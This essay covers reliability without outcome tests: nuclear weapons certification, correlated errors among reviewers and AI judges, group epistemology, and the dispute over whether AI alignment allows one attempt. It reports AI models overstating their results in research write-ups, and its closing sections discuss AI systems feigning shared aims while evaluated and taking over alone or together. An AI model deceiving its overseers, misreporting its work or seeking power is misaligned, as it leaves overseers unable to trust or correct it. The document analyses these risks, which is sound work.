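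A ratio looks more exact than it is. *Use of the QMU Methodology*, a 2009 National Academies report by another committee, found that the laboratories had not agreed whether U meant one standard deviation or two. If the errors follow a bell curve, a ratio of 2 means a failure rate of about one in 44 when U is one standard deviation and about one in 30,000 when it is two. Extreme errors may also be more common than a bell curve predicts. The laboratories did recognise that their estimates of U were uncertain, so they wanted ratios well above 1.

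The evidence behind these numbers is stronger for some parts than for others. Sandia, the laboratory responsible for most of the non-nuclear parts, can test many of them at full scale and in large enough numbers for proper statistics. Los Alamos and Livermore, which design the nuclear parts, have to combine smaller experiments with computer simulations and records of old tests. In May 2026, the head of the agency that runs the laboratories told the Senate that they carry out more than a thousand non-explosive tests a year, according to TASS's *US still has no technical need for explosive nuclear testing*.

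The National Academies committee called the method sound and valuable but had serious criticisms of how the laboratories used it. Their simulations left out some physical processes and replaced physics that nobody fully understood with four adjustable "knobs", which designers set to match past explosions. A simulation tuned this way could reproduce every old test and still be wrong about a weapon that has aged. The laboratories also used their codes to work out which uncertainties mattered most, although the codes were what they were trying to improve. The committee concluded that the method would depend on expert judgement for the foreseeable future.

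The laboratories therefore check each other's judgement. Los Alamos and Livermore competed to design new weapons during the Cold War. Livermore has since assessed the W80, a warhead whose nuclear package Los Alamos designed. The 2015 report's fourth conclusion was that this kind of review was robust but that competition in design was not. The weakness in design competition matters because a reviewer who has never designed a weapon may not know where designs tend to go wrong. Both laboratories also depend on the same limited record of explosions, so a gap in it could mislead both.

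Eardley and colleagues thought members of Congress should also ask how often the experts had been wrong. After informal conversations with weapons scientists, they guessed that about 24 of nearly 1,200 American tests, or 2 per cent, had surprised the people who planned them. They suggested that an outside historian do a proper count. They expected the true risk for today's weapons to be lower, because designers had tested and analysed these more carefully than earlier ones. However, the old designers learned from each surprise. Without tests, their successors would not discover their mistakes, which could accumulate.

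Continued measurement has provided some feedback. Before 2010, experiments found no sign that ageing plutonium was losing the properties that weapons need. Later experiments found gradual changes, though JASON's *Plutonium Aging* (2026) concludes that these changes do not cast doubt on present performance. JASON called some statistical uses of the historical data "risky" and asked for rigorous outside review. It also noted delays to a new facility for plutonium experiments that stop short of a chain reaction.

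President Trump ordered a resumption of nuclear testing in October 2025, but by the following March officials had not decided what a testing programme would look like, according to Newsmax's *State Dept* (2026). In May the energy secretary said there was still no technical need for explosions. He may well be right, but without explosions nobody can count how many of the directors' yearly assurances were correct.

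### When two checks make the same mistake

The National Academies committee imagined two stockpiles to show why shared faults are dangerous. In the first, careless manufacture has made one weapon in ten a dud. In the second, all the weapons are identical, and there is a 10 per cent chance that the designers misjudged a material and no weapon will work. In either stockpile, a single weapon has a 90 per cent chance of working. Firing two weapons from the first stockpile raises the chance that at least one works to 99 per cent, but firing two from the second leaves it at 90 per cent.

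Reviewers are like weapons in this respect. Suppose two reviewers each miss 20 per cent of the errors in a safety report. If they miss them independently, they jointly miss only 4 per cent (0.2 × 0.2). But suppose a tenth of all errors are invisible to everyone in the field, perhaps because they rest on an assumption that everyone accepts. To miss 20 per cent overall, each reviewer must then miss a ninth of the visible errors. The share that *n* reviewers all miss is

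0.1 + 0.9 × (1/9)ⁿ

which is about 11 per cent for two reviewers. Adding more hardly helps:

| Reviewers | Errors missed if independent | If 1% of errors are invisible to all | If 10% are invisible to all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 4.6% | 11.1% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 1.7% | 10.1% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 1.0% | 10.0% |

Adding reviewers with the same blind spots never brings the figure in the last column below 10 per cent. A worse reviewer with different blind spots would be more useful than a second good one who shares the first's. If the second reviewer missed 40 per cent of errors, but independently of the first, the two together would miss only 8 per cent.

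Editors can estimate how many errors remain by comparing two reviewers' lists, but the estimate leaves out errors that neither reviewer can see, and the reviewers would have trouble noticing the omission. If a report contains 100 errors, ten of them invisible to both reviewers, and each reviewer finds 80, about 71 will appear on both lists. Each reviewer has therefore found 71 of the other's 80, or 89 per cent. If each reviewer found that share of all the errors, the total would be 90. Together they have found 89, so they would conclude that about one remains, when 11 do.

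Computer scientists have measured how often this happens. Some safety-critical systems run several versions of a program and follow the majority, because their designers expect separate teams to make different mistakes. Knight and Leveson tested this expectation in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They gave 27 students at two universities the same instructions for a program that decides whether radar signals come from an incoming missile. Each student wrote a version without discussing it with the others. Each version had to pass 200 trial cases before Knight and Leveson ran them all on the same million cases.

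Each program gave the right answer more than 99 per cent of the time, and six never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases. If the failures had been independent, this would have happened about 127 times, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). On two cases, eight programs failed at once.

About half of the faults that Knight and Leveson found involved more than one program. For example, several students had to check whether three points lay on a straight line, and more than one forgot that the angle between them could be 180 degrees as well as zero. The researchers had already corrected the instructions after an earlier experiment, so the instructions were not to blame. Inexperience doesn't fully explain the shared faults either, because the student who had worked most on real-time systems had several faults in common with others.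 Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are harder, so different people make mistakes in the same places. They concluded only that using multiple versions is less reliable than the theory predicts, not that it is useless.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI. Two or more programs failed together on 429 cases, when about 115 would be expected if their failures were independent. Many had used the wrong circle in a geometry calculation, even though they were written by different companies' models and in different programming languages. Taking a majority vote among three programs still removed the unusual mistakes, though not the common one, and reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, while the worst group of three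 failed 419 times.

Engineers cannot easily prove that their checks are independent. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot establish independence for systems that must almost never fail, because joint failures would be too rare to observe. It makes more sense to design the checks to be different. For example, the black-hole safety argument for the Large Hadron Collider had layers that would not all be wrong for the same reason.

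Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, apply the same reasoning to methods for making AI safe. Ten safeguards that each fail 10 per cent of the time will all fail together one time in ten billion if their failures are independent, but 10 per cent of the time if they always fail in the same circumstances. Dung and Mai compared seven methods and judged that six could fail if an AI system applied its safety training to new situations in a dangerous way. They based this judgement on the literature rather than on measurement, and call it exploratory.

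### AI as a checker

AI systems can now find mistakes that human experts miss. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., October 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished calculations in theoretical physics, a typical one of which would take a leading physicist up to a day. The model got 49 right, at an average cost of less than $3 per calculation. Graders first marked several of its answers wrong, but the mistakes turned out to be in the human solutions. At this price, a safety team could have a model redo every calculation in a report from scratch, instead of asking a colleague to look over the important ones.

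These problems were well defined, however, and each had one right answer. Castle Bravo's designers could have had all their sums checked and still left out the reaction in lithium-7. AI is also less dependable when it reports on its own open-ended work. Epoch AI, a research group, asked two models to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently developed (October 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). One achieved 15 per cent of the human method's improvement and the other 2 per cent, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. A project should therefore not rely solely on the model that did the research to check it.

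Using several models brings back the problem of shared mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked AI judges which of two answers was better and compared their mistakes. With *n* judges and an average correlation ρ between their errors, the judges provide as much independent evidence as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

judges who err separately. The researchers made ten judges out of five small models by giving each model two different sets of instructions. The ten judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.21, so together they were worth about 3.5. By the same formula, even a thousand such judges would be worth fewer than five. The most capable models were more accurate but shared more of their errors, as the results on one set of 400 questions show:

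| Judges | Average accuracy | Worth in independent judges | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 small models, each used as two judges | 63% | 3.8 | 60% |
| 3 leading models (GPT, Claude and Grok) | 92% | 1.4 | 93% |
| 6 leading models | 89% | 1.9 | 90% |
| 6 leading and 5 small | 78% | 3.8 | 92% |

The three leading models, each from a different company, all made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have by chance. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that accurate models tend to make the same mistakes, and that models from the same developer do so more than others. Hossain and colleagues found little difference between leading models from one company and those from several, so switching companies may not make errors much more independent.

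Accuracy still matters more than independence when the gap in ability is large. The three best models did better on their own than the mixed group of 11. But adding five much weaker models to the six leading ones slightly raised the majority's accuracy. Part of that gain may have come from breaking ties, because the researchers counted ties as wrong answers.

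## Can a group be reliable if its members are biased?

A majority vote can be more accurate than most of the voters, and several philosophers think science works in a similar way. If they are right, the individual standard is mistaken, because objectivity depends on the community rather than on each researcher. A community could be reliable even if its members stayed as biased as anyone else, and experiment would not be the only good way to correct their mistakes.

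### Criticism instead of impartiality

Karl Popper argued in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) that scientific objectivity depends on whether rivals can criticize what scientists publish, not on whether the scientists are impartial. He imagined Robinson Crusoe building a laboratory on his island and writing papers that happened to agree with the results accepted elsewhere. Popper denied that this would be science, because Crusoe would have nobody to correct his prejudices or make him explain himself clearly.

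Criticism does not always work, and in *The Fate of Knowledge* (2002) the philosopher Helen Longino gave four conditions for effective criticism. A community needs public places for criticism, such as journals, and its members must change their views in response to it. The members must share some standards, so that a critic can appeal to something the other side accepts. They must also judge arguments on their merits, not by the power of the person making them. The engineers who opposed the Challenger launch could state their objections, but their managers had the authority to overrule them.

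A field without outcome tests could meet all four conditions, though agreeing on standards is harder there. Engineers who disagree about a bridge will usually accept the result of a load test, but experts who disagree about whether a technology could end human life may not agree on anything that would settle the matter.

The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber gave Popper's view some psychological support in 2011. They argued that reasoning evolved to help people persuade others and avoid being misled, so people are lazy about checking their own arguments and much stricter with other people's. One of their examples is a puzzle about four cards that show E, K, 4 and 7, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The task is to choose which cards to turn over to check that every card with a vowel has an even number on the back. The answer is E and 7, since a vowel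 behind the 7 would break the rule. In a 1998 experiment by David Moshman and Molly Geil, 9 per cent of students working alone got this right, compared with 75 per cent of small groups.

Groups do well on this puzzle because anyone who sees the answer can prove it to the others. Few arguments about one-shot problems are that conclusive, and forecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament argued for months without changing many minds. Mercier and Sperber also accept that discussion can make people more extreme when they already agree, because they all argue for the same side.

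### Ambition can spread people out

Criticism also requires somebody to keep working on the rival theory. The philosophers Philip Kitcher and Michael Strevens have argued that scientists' desire for credit can help with this.

Suppose ten chemists want to discover the structure of a molecule. One method has a 70 per cent chance of being the right one and another has a 30 per cent chance. If every chemist chose the better method, nobody would try the other. But a chemist who wants the prize will notice that sharing the better method with nine others gives only a 7 per cent chance of winning, whereas working alone on the other gives 30 per cent. Chemists will keep switching until seven use the better method and three use the other, when each has a 10 per cent chance. The group then tries both methods, though none of its members intended that result.

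This is a good defence of selfish motives, but it does not show that biased beliefs are harmless. All ten chemists agree about the probabilities, and the three who work on the less likely method know that it is less likely. A researcher could meet the individual standard and still choose to work on that method.

Credit also has to go to whoever turns out to be right. But if a geologist predicts how a waste repository will behave over 10,000 years, nobody can check the prediction in the geologist's lifetime. Researchers on such questions instead earn credit by impressing their colleagues, which may encourage them to agree with one another.

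### When sharing less helps

Kevin Zollman, another philosopher, looked for a way to keep rival theories alive that did not depend on a desire for prizes. Zollman (2007), in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, imagines four doctors who must choose between an old treatment, whose success rate they know, and a new one that may be better or worse. Each uses whichever treatment seems more likely to be better, so only C and D try the new one:

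| Doctor | Chance that the new treatment is better, at first | After hearing both results |
|---|---|---|
| A | 33% | 18% |
| B | 49% | 30% |
| C | 51% | 32% |
| D | 66% | 46% |

The new treatment is better, but C and D are unlucky. Each gets a disappointing result that had a 40 per cent chance if the new treatment was better and a 60 per cent chance if it was worse. By Bayes's rule, each result multiplies the odds that the new treatment is better by 0.4/0.6, or two thirds. D's odds start at 66 to 34, or about 1.94. After both results they fall to 0.86, a probability of 46 per cent.

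All four doctors now prefer the old treatment. They learn nothing about the new treatment by using the old one, so they never discover their mistake. Two such results in a row would occur 16 per cent of the time. If D had not heard about C's patients, D would still have thought the new treatment 56 per cent likely to be better and would have kept testing it.

Zollman then simulated larger groups, running each arrangement 10,000 times. Researchers who sat in a ring and saw only their two neighbours' results found the better option more often than those who saw everyone's, but they took much longer. A later paper, *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (Zollman, 2009), found that giving researchers extreme opinions at the start also kept both options under study for longer. But when researchers had both extreme opinions and limited information, they never agreed.

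The ring's advantage depends heavily on how much the two options' success rates differ. Zollman gave the old option a 50 per cent success rate and the new one 50.1 per cent. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) reports results from the same simulation with larger differences. In groups of ten whose members each made 1,000 trials a round, the ring's advantage shrank to less than two percentage points when the better option succeeded 51 per cent of the time, and vanished at 52.5 per cent.

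Larger groups also gained little from sharing less. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original success rates, those who shared everything were right 99.12 per cent of the time, after 20 rounds on average. Those in the ring were always right but needed 1,977 rounds.

Rosenstock and colleagues concluded that sharing less helps only when learning is difficult, which happens when the group is small, its members collect little data at a time or the options are nearly equal. Even then, they recommend that the community instead demand more data before accepting a theory, or that some members keep testing the less promising one. Either approach makes the community less likely to settle on the wrong theory too early, without requiring anyone to ignore good evidence.

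### Good members and bad groups

In *The Independence Thesis*, Mayo-Wilson, Zollman and Danks (2011) asked more generally whether a good method for one scientist is also a good method for a community. They argued that a method can be good for either one without being good for the other. In their model, scientists repeatedly choose between several options and see their own results and their neighbours'. A method succeeds if the chance of choosing the best option approaches 100 per cent as the rounds continue.

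A method can succeed for one person and fail for a group. Suppose a scientist usually picks the option that has done best so far, but in round *n* picks one at random with probability 1/*n*ᵏ. Here *k* is the number of people whose results the scientist sees, including their own. This seems sensible, since someone with more data has less need to explore. For a scientist working alone, *k* is 1 and the expected number of random picks is

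1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …

This sum grows without limit, so the scientist never stops testing every option. If two scientists share their results, *k* is 2 and the expected number for each of them is

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …

This never exceeds 1.65. Together the two can expect only about three random picks, however long they work, and they may settle permanently on a poor option. Each explores less because of the other's data.

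Scientists who are unreliable alone can also be reliable as a group. Suppose each scientist has a favourite option, picks it with probability 1/*n* in round *n*, and otherwise picks whatever has done best so far. A scientist working alone could easily miss the best option, because they would try only their favourite and the current leader. But if every option is somebody's favourite, someone will keep testing the best one. Their neighbours will see how well it does, and it will eventually spread to everyone.

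Mayo-Wilson and colleagues also prove that, in their model, a group must succeed if each member's method would succeed regardless of who else is in the group. But the group can succeed even if its members' methods do not meet this condition.

Rich and Liu (2024), in *The Independence Thesis in Practice*, doubt that irrational members are often the reason real groups succeed. They accept that this is possible but say it would be quite a coincidence if people's mistakes regularly helped the group. Someone who seems irrational may be cooperating. For example, a diner who ignores a website's glowing reviews and tries somewhere else gives other diners some independent information.

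Their doubt is a good reason not to rely on bias. The scientists with favourites succeed only because their favourites cover every option. If they all had the same favourite, their stubbornness would do nothing for the alternatives.

### When no more evidence arrives

Zollman's ring keeps an option open until better evidence arrives, so it may not help researchers on one-shot problems, even though they often work in the small groups with little data that seem to need it most. D's ignorance of C's result was useful only because D was going to treat more patients. If the four doctors had needed to make a final choice that day, they should have pooled everything they knew. They would still have been wrong in this case, but over many such choices they would be right more often.

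The independence results depend even more on further evidence, because they define success by long-run outcomes. A method that chose badly for the first million rounds could still count as successful. Stubborn scientists are harmless in these models because their neighbours' results eventually correct them, but without new results, a stubborn scientist with a false theory keeps it.

In other models, people exchange opinions but nobody learns anything new. *Beliefs and Social Networks* (Zollman 2025) reviews several. In one, everyone repeatedly replaces their estimate with the average of their own and their contacts' estimates. They almost always end up agreeing, but well-connected people have too much influence because others count their opinions again in every round.

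Suppose one researcher talks to nine others, who do not talk to one another. If each repeatedly averages their own estimate equally with those they hear, they will eventually agree on a weighted average of their initial estimates, in which the central researcher's counts for 36 per cent and each of the others' for 7 per cent. An outsider could mistake this for ten experts independently reaching the same conclusion. In two experiments that Zollman describes, groups' estimates leaned towards the first guesses of their best-connected members.

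People can also mislead one another without any bias. Suppose several people take turns secretly drawing three marbles from a bag of red and blue ones, and each then announces which colour they think is more common. You draw two blue and one red, but the three people before you have all said "red". The first must have drawn at least two reds, which cancels out your evidence, and the second person's answer makes red slightly more likely. You therefore say "red" despite your own draw, and so does the next person. Economists call this an information cascade. The group may be wrong even if most of the marbles its members have drawn are blue.

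The people drawing marbles would do better if they announced what they had drawn instead of what they had concluded. Similarly, a panel on a one-shot problem can ask its members to write down their estimates and evidence before they hear anyone else's. However, Testori (2026), in *Free Information Disrupts Even Bayesian Crowds*, reports simulations in which unrestricted exchange made groups less accurate even though their members were cooperative and processed information perfectly. The risk was greatest when members mainly communicated with others like themselves.

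Popper's view depends less on outcome tests than the network models do, because critics can still find a faulty step in an argument, as Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom did with the safety case for particle colliders. But criticism removes only the mistakes that somebody in the community can see, so correlated errors may remain however much criticism there is.

### When one member can act alone

So far, the group has only had to reach the right conclusion, but in some groups individual members can act before the others have agreed. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine 20 countries that could each cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles. Nineteen decide the risks are too great, but the twentieth disagrees and goes ahead.

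As a group grows, the average of its members' independent estimates tends to get closer to the truth, but the highest estimate tends to get further above it. If any member can act alone, the most optimistic one decides for everybody. Bostrom and his co-authors call this problem the *unilateralist's curse*.

None of the members has to be selfish or biased. Suppose a project would do harm, with a true value of −1, and each country's estimate has a random error that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The errors are as likely to be too low as too high. Each country then has a 16 per cent chance of wrongly thinking that the project would do good. With *N* countries, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is

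1 − 0.84ᴺ

A table can compare this with two remedies, making the estimates more accurate and holding a vote:

| Rule | Chance that the harmful project goes ahead, 5 countries | 20 countries |
|---|---|---|
| Any country may act | 58% | 97% |
| Any country may act, but errors are half as large | 11% | 37% |
| A majority must agree | 3% | Less than 0.01% |

Better individual judgement helps a lot, but a vote helps much more. The figures for the vote depend on the countries making their mistakes independently. If all 20 relied on the same faulty climate model, a vote would offer little more protection than a single country's opinion.

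A vote is not always possible, so Bostrom and colleagues propose a general "principle of conformity". Anyone who could act alone should become less willing to do so, by enough to cancel out the curse. That person might discuss the evidence with the others, follow existing laws or imagine how a vote would go. They could also require a higher estimate of a project's value before acting. In one version of the model, where projects are as likely to be good as bad, a member of a pair should act only if their estimate is above 0.54, and a member of a group of four only if it is above 1.

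The principle restricts people's actions but leaves them free to believe what they like. Bostrom and colleagues suggest the slogan "comply in action, defy in thought". American biologists did something like this in 1974, when they agreed to pause experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. They could still argue freely during the pause, because arguing carried no risk of releasing anything from a laboratory. The following February they met at Asilomar in California and settled on safety guidelines.

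The unilateralist's curse also applies when any member can block a project. If a safety treaty needs every country's signature, the country least worried about the danger can stop it. Under the principle of conformity, that country would sign despite its doubts, so the principle does not always favour doing less.

One objection is that the principle would have stopped many people we now admire. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, though most officials with access to them presumably thought he should not. Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support them, as *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online essay, points out. They reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies discouraged independent action so strongly that the curse may have been a useful counterweight.

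The historical record is also a poor guide to one-shot problems, because it contains only gambles that humanity survived. In 1859 the landowner Thomas Austin released imported rabbits in Australia, expecting them to do little harm. They destroyed large areas of farmland, and nobody has managed to get rid of them, but Australians could learn from the mistake. Even if most unilateral acts had turned out well, this would not show that people should be as willing to act alone when the act could kill everyone.

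Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, argues that institutions already control the problem in much of ordinary life. A chemist who finds a promising malaria drug should usually pass it on despite signs of side effects, because later stages of testing exist to catch them. Many institutions even use people's biases, as courts do when they set two partisan lawyers against each other. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most with rare disasters, weak regulation and new technologies, where such protection is missing.

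He gives the example of experiments that make flu viruses more dangerous in order to study them. When critics challenged the work, the scientists pointed to internal reviews and to reviews by researchers with similar priorities. Such reviews may be adequate for most research, but nobody had designed them to assess a small chance of an enormous disaster. They also fail Popper's test, because a review by allies is weak criticism.

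### Does existential risk need bolder research?

If criticism and a range of views can partly replace experiment, it matters whether the people who study existential risk have enough of either. The philosopher Adrian Currie thinks that the usual incentives in science would give them too narrow a range of ideas. In *Existential Risk, Creativity & Well-Adapted Science*, he distinguishes "cold" searches, which work methodically through ideas close to the accepted ones, from "hot" searches, which jump to distant ones. He calls a community creative if it is likely to explore a wide range of solutions, even if each member is cautious.

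Currie argues that modern science rewards cold searches. Scientists need their colleagues' approval to publish and to win grants, and funders prefer projects with predictable results. The head of a large laboratory who pursues a strange idea risks the careers of everyone who works there. Young scientists have even more reason to be careful, since only three or four in every hundred British PhD students will get a permanent university post.

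This may suit most research, but Currie thinks it suits existential risk badly. Dangers from new technology have no precedent. Existential risks also involve systems, such as trade, health and communications after an extreme solar flare, that affect one another and are hard to study in isolation. Nobody knows whether the list of possible dangers is complete. He recommends learning from palaeontologists, who also have little evidence and make progress by speculating freely and borrowing methods from any field that might help.

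People who study existential risk may have to act sooner than palaeontologists, and with less prospect of new evidence. In 2017 researchers proposed a new family tree for the dinosaurs, and Currie is glad that the question is now open. It can stay open for decades without hurting anyone, and new fossils may help to settle it. In the study of existential risk, a hot search would give researchers more dangers to worry about but no way of telling which were real.

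Wu and O'Connor point out in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?* (2022) that whatever keeps scientists' approaches diverse can also do harm by delaying agreement on a successful theory. Currie acknowledges that his account does not clearly distinguish a creative search from a chaotic one, and that his list of what makes science conservative is speculative.

His argument is strongest early in research, when people are deciding which dangers to investigate, because considering a strange idea takes little effort and missing a real danger could be catastrophic. It is much weaker as advice about how to respond to a danger. The unilateralist's curse is a reason to encourage mavericks who write papers but restrain those who could release particles into the atmosphere.

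### Does the field share too many assumptions?

Much of the money for research on existential risk comes from wealthy donors rather than the cautious committees that Currie describes. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who worked at institutes in the field, argue that one outlook has still dominated it, which they call the "techno-utopian approach". It combines three beliefs: that people should explore ways of becoming more than human, that a future with more happy beings is better, and that improving the very long-term future matters most.

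They argue that researchers have built these values into the definition of the risk. In 2013, Bostrom counted a permanent failure to reach "technological maturity" as an existential catastrophe. By that definition, a society that lived fairly and sustainably for a billion years without major technical progress would belong in the same category as extinction. Two researchers could therefore agree on how likely each future is and still give different figures for existential risk, because they disagree about which futures are bad.

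Cremer and Kemp want researchers to study the causes of extinction separately from what would make it bad. In a book version of the paper (2024), they add that most people in the field work in Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area. They call for more varied researchers and methods, and for the public to have a say in the policies researchers recommend.

Defenders of the field can reply that an unusual moral view may be correct, and Cremer and Kemp agree that being unrepresentative does not make a view wrong. Defenders also say that people with many different moral views have reasons to prevent extinction, such as duties to future generations. Cremer and Kemp accept this too, but argue that these reasons do not support the stronger claim that the distant future should usually outweigh the needs of people alive today.

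The complaint about definitions does not apply to estimates of human extinction, which people can define without deciding what kind of future is best. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, experts still gave extinction a much higher probability than superforecasters did. More of the experts than of the superforecasters had links to effective altruism, but they may have joined that movement because they already had good reasons to worry.

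Separating facts from values would make the estimates easier to interpret, but the decisions would still depend on values. Someone has to judge how bad a failure would be before anyone can work out how much evidence of safety is enough. The public has a strong claim to take part in that judgement because everyone would bear the loss. It can contribute less to estimating the probabilities, since college graduates' estimates of the chance of extinction varied enormously with the wording of the question.

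Recruiting people with different values would also not necessarily make the field's estimates more reliable. Researchers from ten countries, with different moral outlooks, could all trust the same faulty model. To reduce correlated errors, the field would need people who disagree about how a catastrophe might happen and who have the data and standing to make others listen.

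## Does AI alignment allow only one attempt?

People who study existential risk disagree sharply about AI, and much of the dispute concerns alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the aims their developers intend. Alignment is hard because developers train a system on examples and rewards instead of writing its aims directly, so the system may learn something they did not mean to teach.

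Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that alignment is a one-shot problem. He expects that someone will eventually run a system that could kill everyone, or permanently take control from them, if its aims were wrong. The first such run is the *first critical try*, and if it goes badly enough, nobody will be able to make a second.

### Testing systems that are too weak to kill anyone

In *AGI Ruin*, a 2022 list of arguments about artificial general intelligence (AGI), Yudkowsky claimed that alignment allows only one attempt. He agreed that researchers could learn a good deal from weaker systems, and thought that people would solve the problem if they had a hundred years and unlimited retries. He would also have accepted a powerful system with a less than even chance of killing more than a billion people.

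He worried about how developers correct a system. They normally let it make mistakes, label them and adjust it. They cannot do this with a mistake that kills everyone, so they have to train the system in safer conditions and rely on its good behaviour lasting. Some faults may not appear until a system is more capable. For example, a system can pretend to share its developers' aims only once it understands that they are judging it. Researchers could try to provoke such faults early in a laboratory, but only those that somebody has predicted.

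In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call the periods on either side of the first critical try "before" and "after". The book's online supplement, *A Closer Look at Before and After*, imagines people considering making their colleague Bob dictator of their country. They could first make him mock dictator of a town and see whether he abuses his power. But the townspeople could beat Bob up and deny him the real job, so his good behaviour there would be weak evidence of what he would do with an army.

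Researchers could try to get around this by fooling a weak AI system into thinking it has a chance to seize power. However, a system they can fool is different from one they can't, so they need a theory of how AI systems change as they improve to apply the result to a more capable system. They can't test that theory against outcomes before the first critical try.

The supplement compares this to relying on Newton's mechanics before Einstein. Newton's theory had made accurate predictions in a huge range of cases, and one of the few signs of trouble was a tiny discrepancy in the orbit of Mercury. Anyone who used the theory to send cargo between the stars at close to the speed of light would have failed. To prevent this, a regulator would have had to forbid the trip because of Mercury's orbit, despite seemingly overwhelming evidence for Newton's theory.

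This example shows that a very successful theory can fail in new conditions, but not how often that happens. Newton's mechanics also worked well enough to take people to the Moon, even though nobody had gone there before to test it.

Yudkowsky's 2026 essay, *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, adds a military example. After the First World War, France built the Maginot Line, a chain of forts along its borders. French commanders left a gap at the Ardennes forest because they thought an invading army would need at least three days to get through, long enough to send troops. In 1940 the Germans came through faster than that, and France fell. French soldiers had fought many battles and learned from them, but the country had only one chance to win the war.

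Readers who knew more military history replied that France had built the forts partly to push a German attack north into Belgium, where the French army could meet it. That makes the plan more sensible than it sounds, though the Ardennes was still its weak point. One reader also pointed out that Germany had only one attempt at its invasion too, and the invasion succeeded. Having only one attempt makes failure more serious, but the claim that failure is likely still needs its own argument.

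### How much can people learn beforehand?

In a 2022 reply to *AGI Ruin*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano wrote that Yudkowsky often conflated the claim that alignment has to work on the first critical try with the claim that people can't learn anything about alignment from experiments and failures before then. Christiano accepted the first claim, but he expected people to learn a lot beforehand through the same trial, error and repair that engineers use elsewhere.

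He also objected that Yudkowsky's stories usually feature a system far cleverer than it would need to be to defeat humanity. The first dangerous system would more plausibly be only just capable enough to do so. It would then resemble earlier systems that researchers had already studied and could use to help them deal with it.

Sam Marks, then a graduate student in mathematics, had privately written a similar list of objections. He expected AI systems to try to deceive people before they could do it well, much as children tell obvious lies before convincing ones. Researchers could then catch the early attempts and learn to prevent them. Yudkowsky had already argued that this might not be enough, because a fault that developers suppress in a weak system may return in a stronger one.

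The philosopher Joe Carlsmith pointed out that a first critical try need not be frightening. Anyone who sips from a newly opened bottle of water is making one, because the water would kill them if it were poisoned, but they have good reason to think it is safe. People also sometimes do difficult things correctly the first time, such as landing on the Moon, by practising in similar enough conditions. The worry about AI is that there may be no safe conditions similar enough to practise in.

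Carlsmith also distinguished four ways in which AI systems could be in a position to take over, each with its own first critical try:

| Who could take over | Could people avoid ever reaching this point? | What would have to happen |
|---|---|---|
| One system alone | Perhaps, by keeping the rest of the world strong enough to stop it | That system tries |
| Several systems working together | This is harder, because people may need some AI systems to restrain others | They all try, and manage to coordinate |
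| Several systems acting separately within a short time | This is harder still, because preventing coordination is not enough | They all seek power at about the same time |
| Several systems acting separately over a long time | This is easier than over a short time, because people can notice and respond | They keep seeking power and people fail to correct it |

These distinctions imply that the number of critical tries is partly a matter of choice. If no single AI system is ever strong enough to take over, people can survive a fault in one of them. Yudkowsky and Soares reply in the supplement that a plan for AI systems to police one another would have to work the first time. The complete plan would, but people could survive and learn from the failure of many of its parts.

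### Does it matter if progress is gradual?

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, doubt that there is a sharp line between "before" and "after". They have a stake in the question, because their company, Mechanize, works on automating jobs with AI and critics accuse it of helping to destroy the world. They expect a long period in which AI systems can resist control in some circumstances but not in others. Microsoft is already in this position, since nobody could easily shut it down but it could not conquer the world. During that period, developers could notice and correct faults. They point out that OpenAI's models became much easier to control between GPT-1 and GPT-5, because the company released them, saw what went wrong and fixed it in later versions.

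In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Kraus (2025) also finds that the book does not explain why there would be such a clean break. He allows that AI might suddenly become much more capable at some threshold, as human intelligence outstripped that of chimpanzees, but thinks this is far from certain. He also doubts the book's story in which the makers of an AI called Sable have done no real safety testing, even though it can solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics. By the summer of 2026, Anthropic was testing its models for misalignment before release and publishing some of the failures, which supports Kraus's view that people would not be as oblivious as the story assumes.

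Gradual progress still leaves a first critical try, because some AI system must be the first whose failure people could not reverse, even if nobody can tell which it is. Yudkowsky notes that the German army also entered France one battalion at a time. But smaller steps do make each system a better guide to the next. They help most if researchers have time to study one system before someone builds its successor, which depends on how fast the companies move.

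Barnett and his colleagues also complain that nothing could prove Yudkowsky and Soares wrong. When AI systems behave badly, Yudkowsky and Soares count it as evidence of strange aims, and when a system is friendly, they say its developers trained it to sound friendly. Barnett and his colleagues compare this to suspecting that a coworker who brings biscuits to the office plans to poison everyone. The suspicion could be true, but nobody should believe it without specific evidence.

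The complaint is fair when applied to claims about what AI systems want, since a theory about their aims should predict something about the systems people can already study. But the absence of any plot to kill everyone is weak evidence for either side, because a system that understood that a plot would fail would have no reason to try one.

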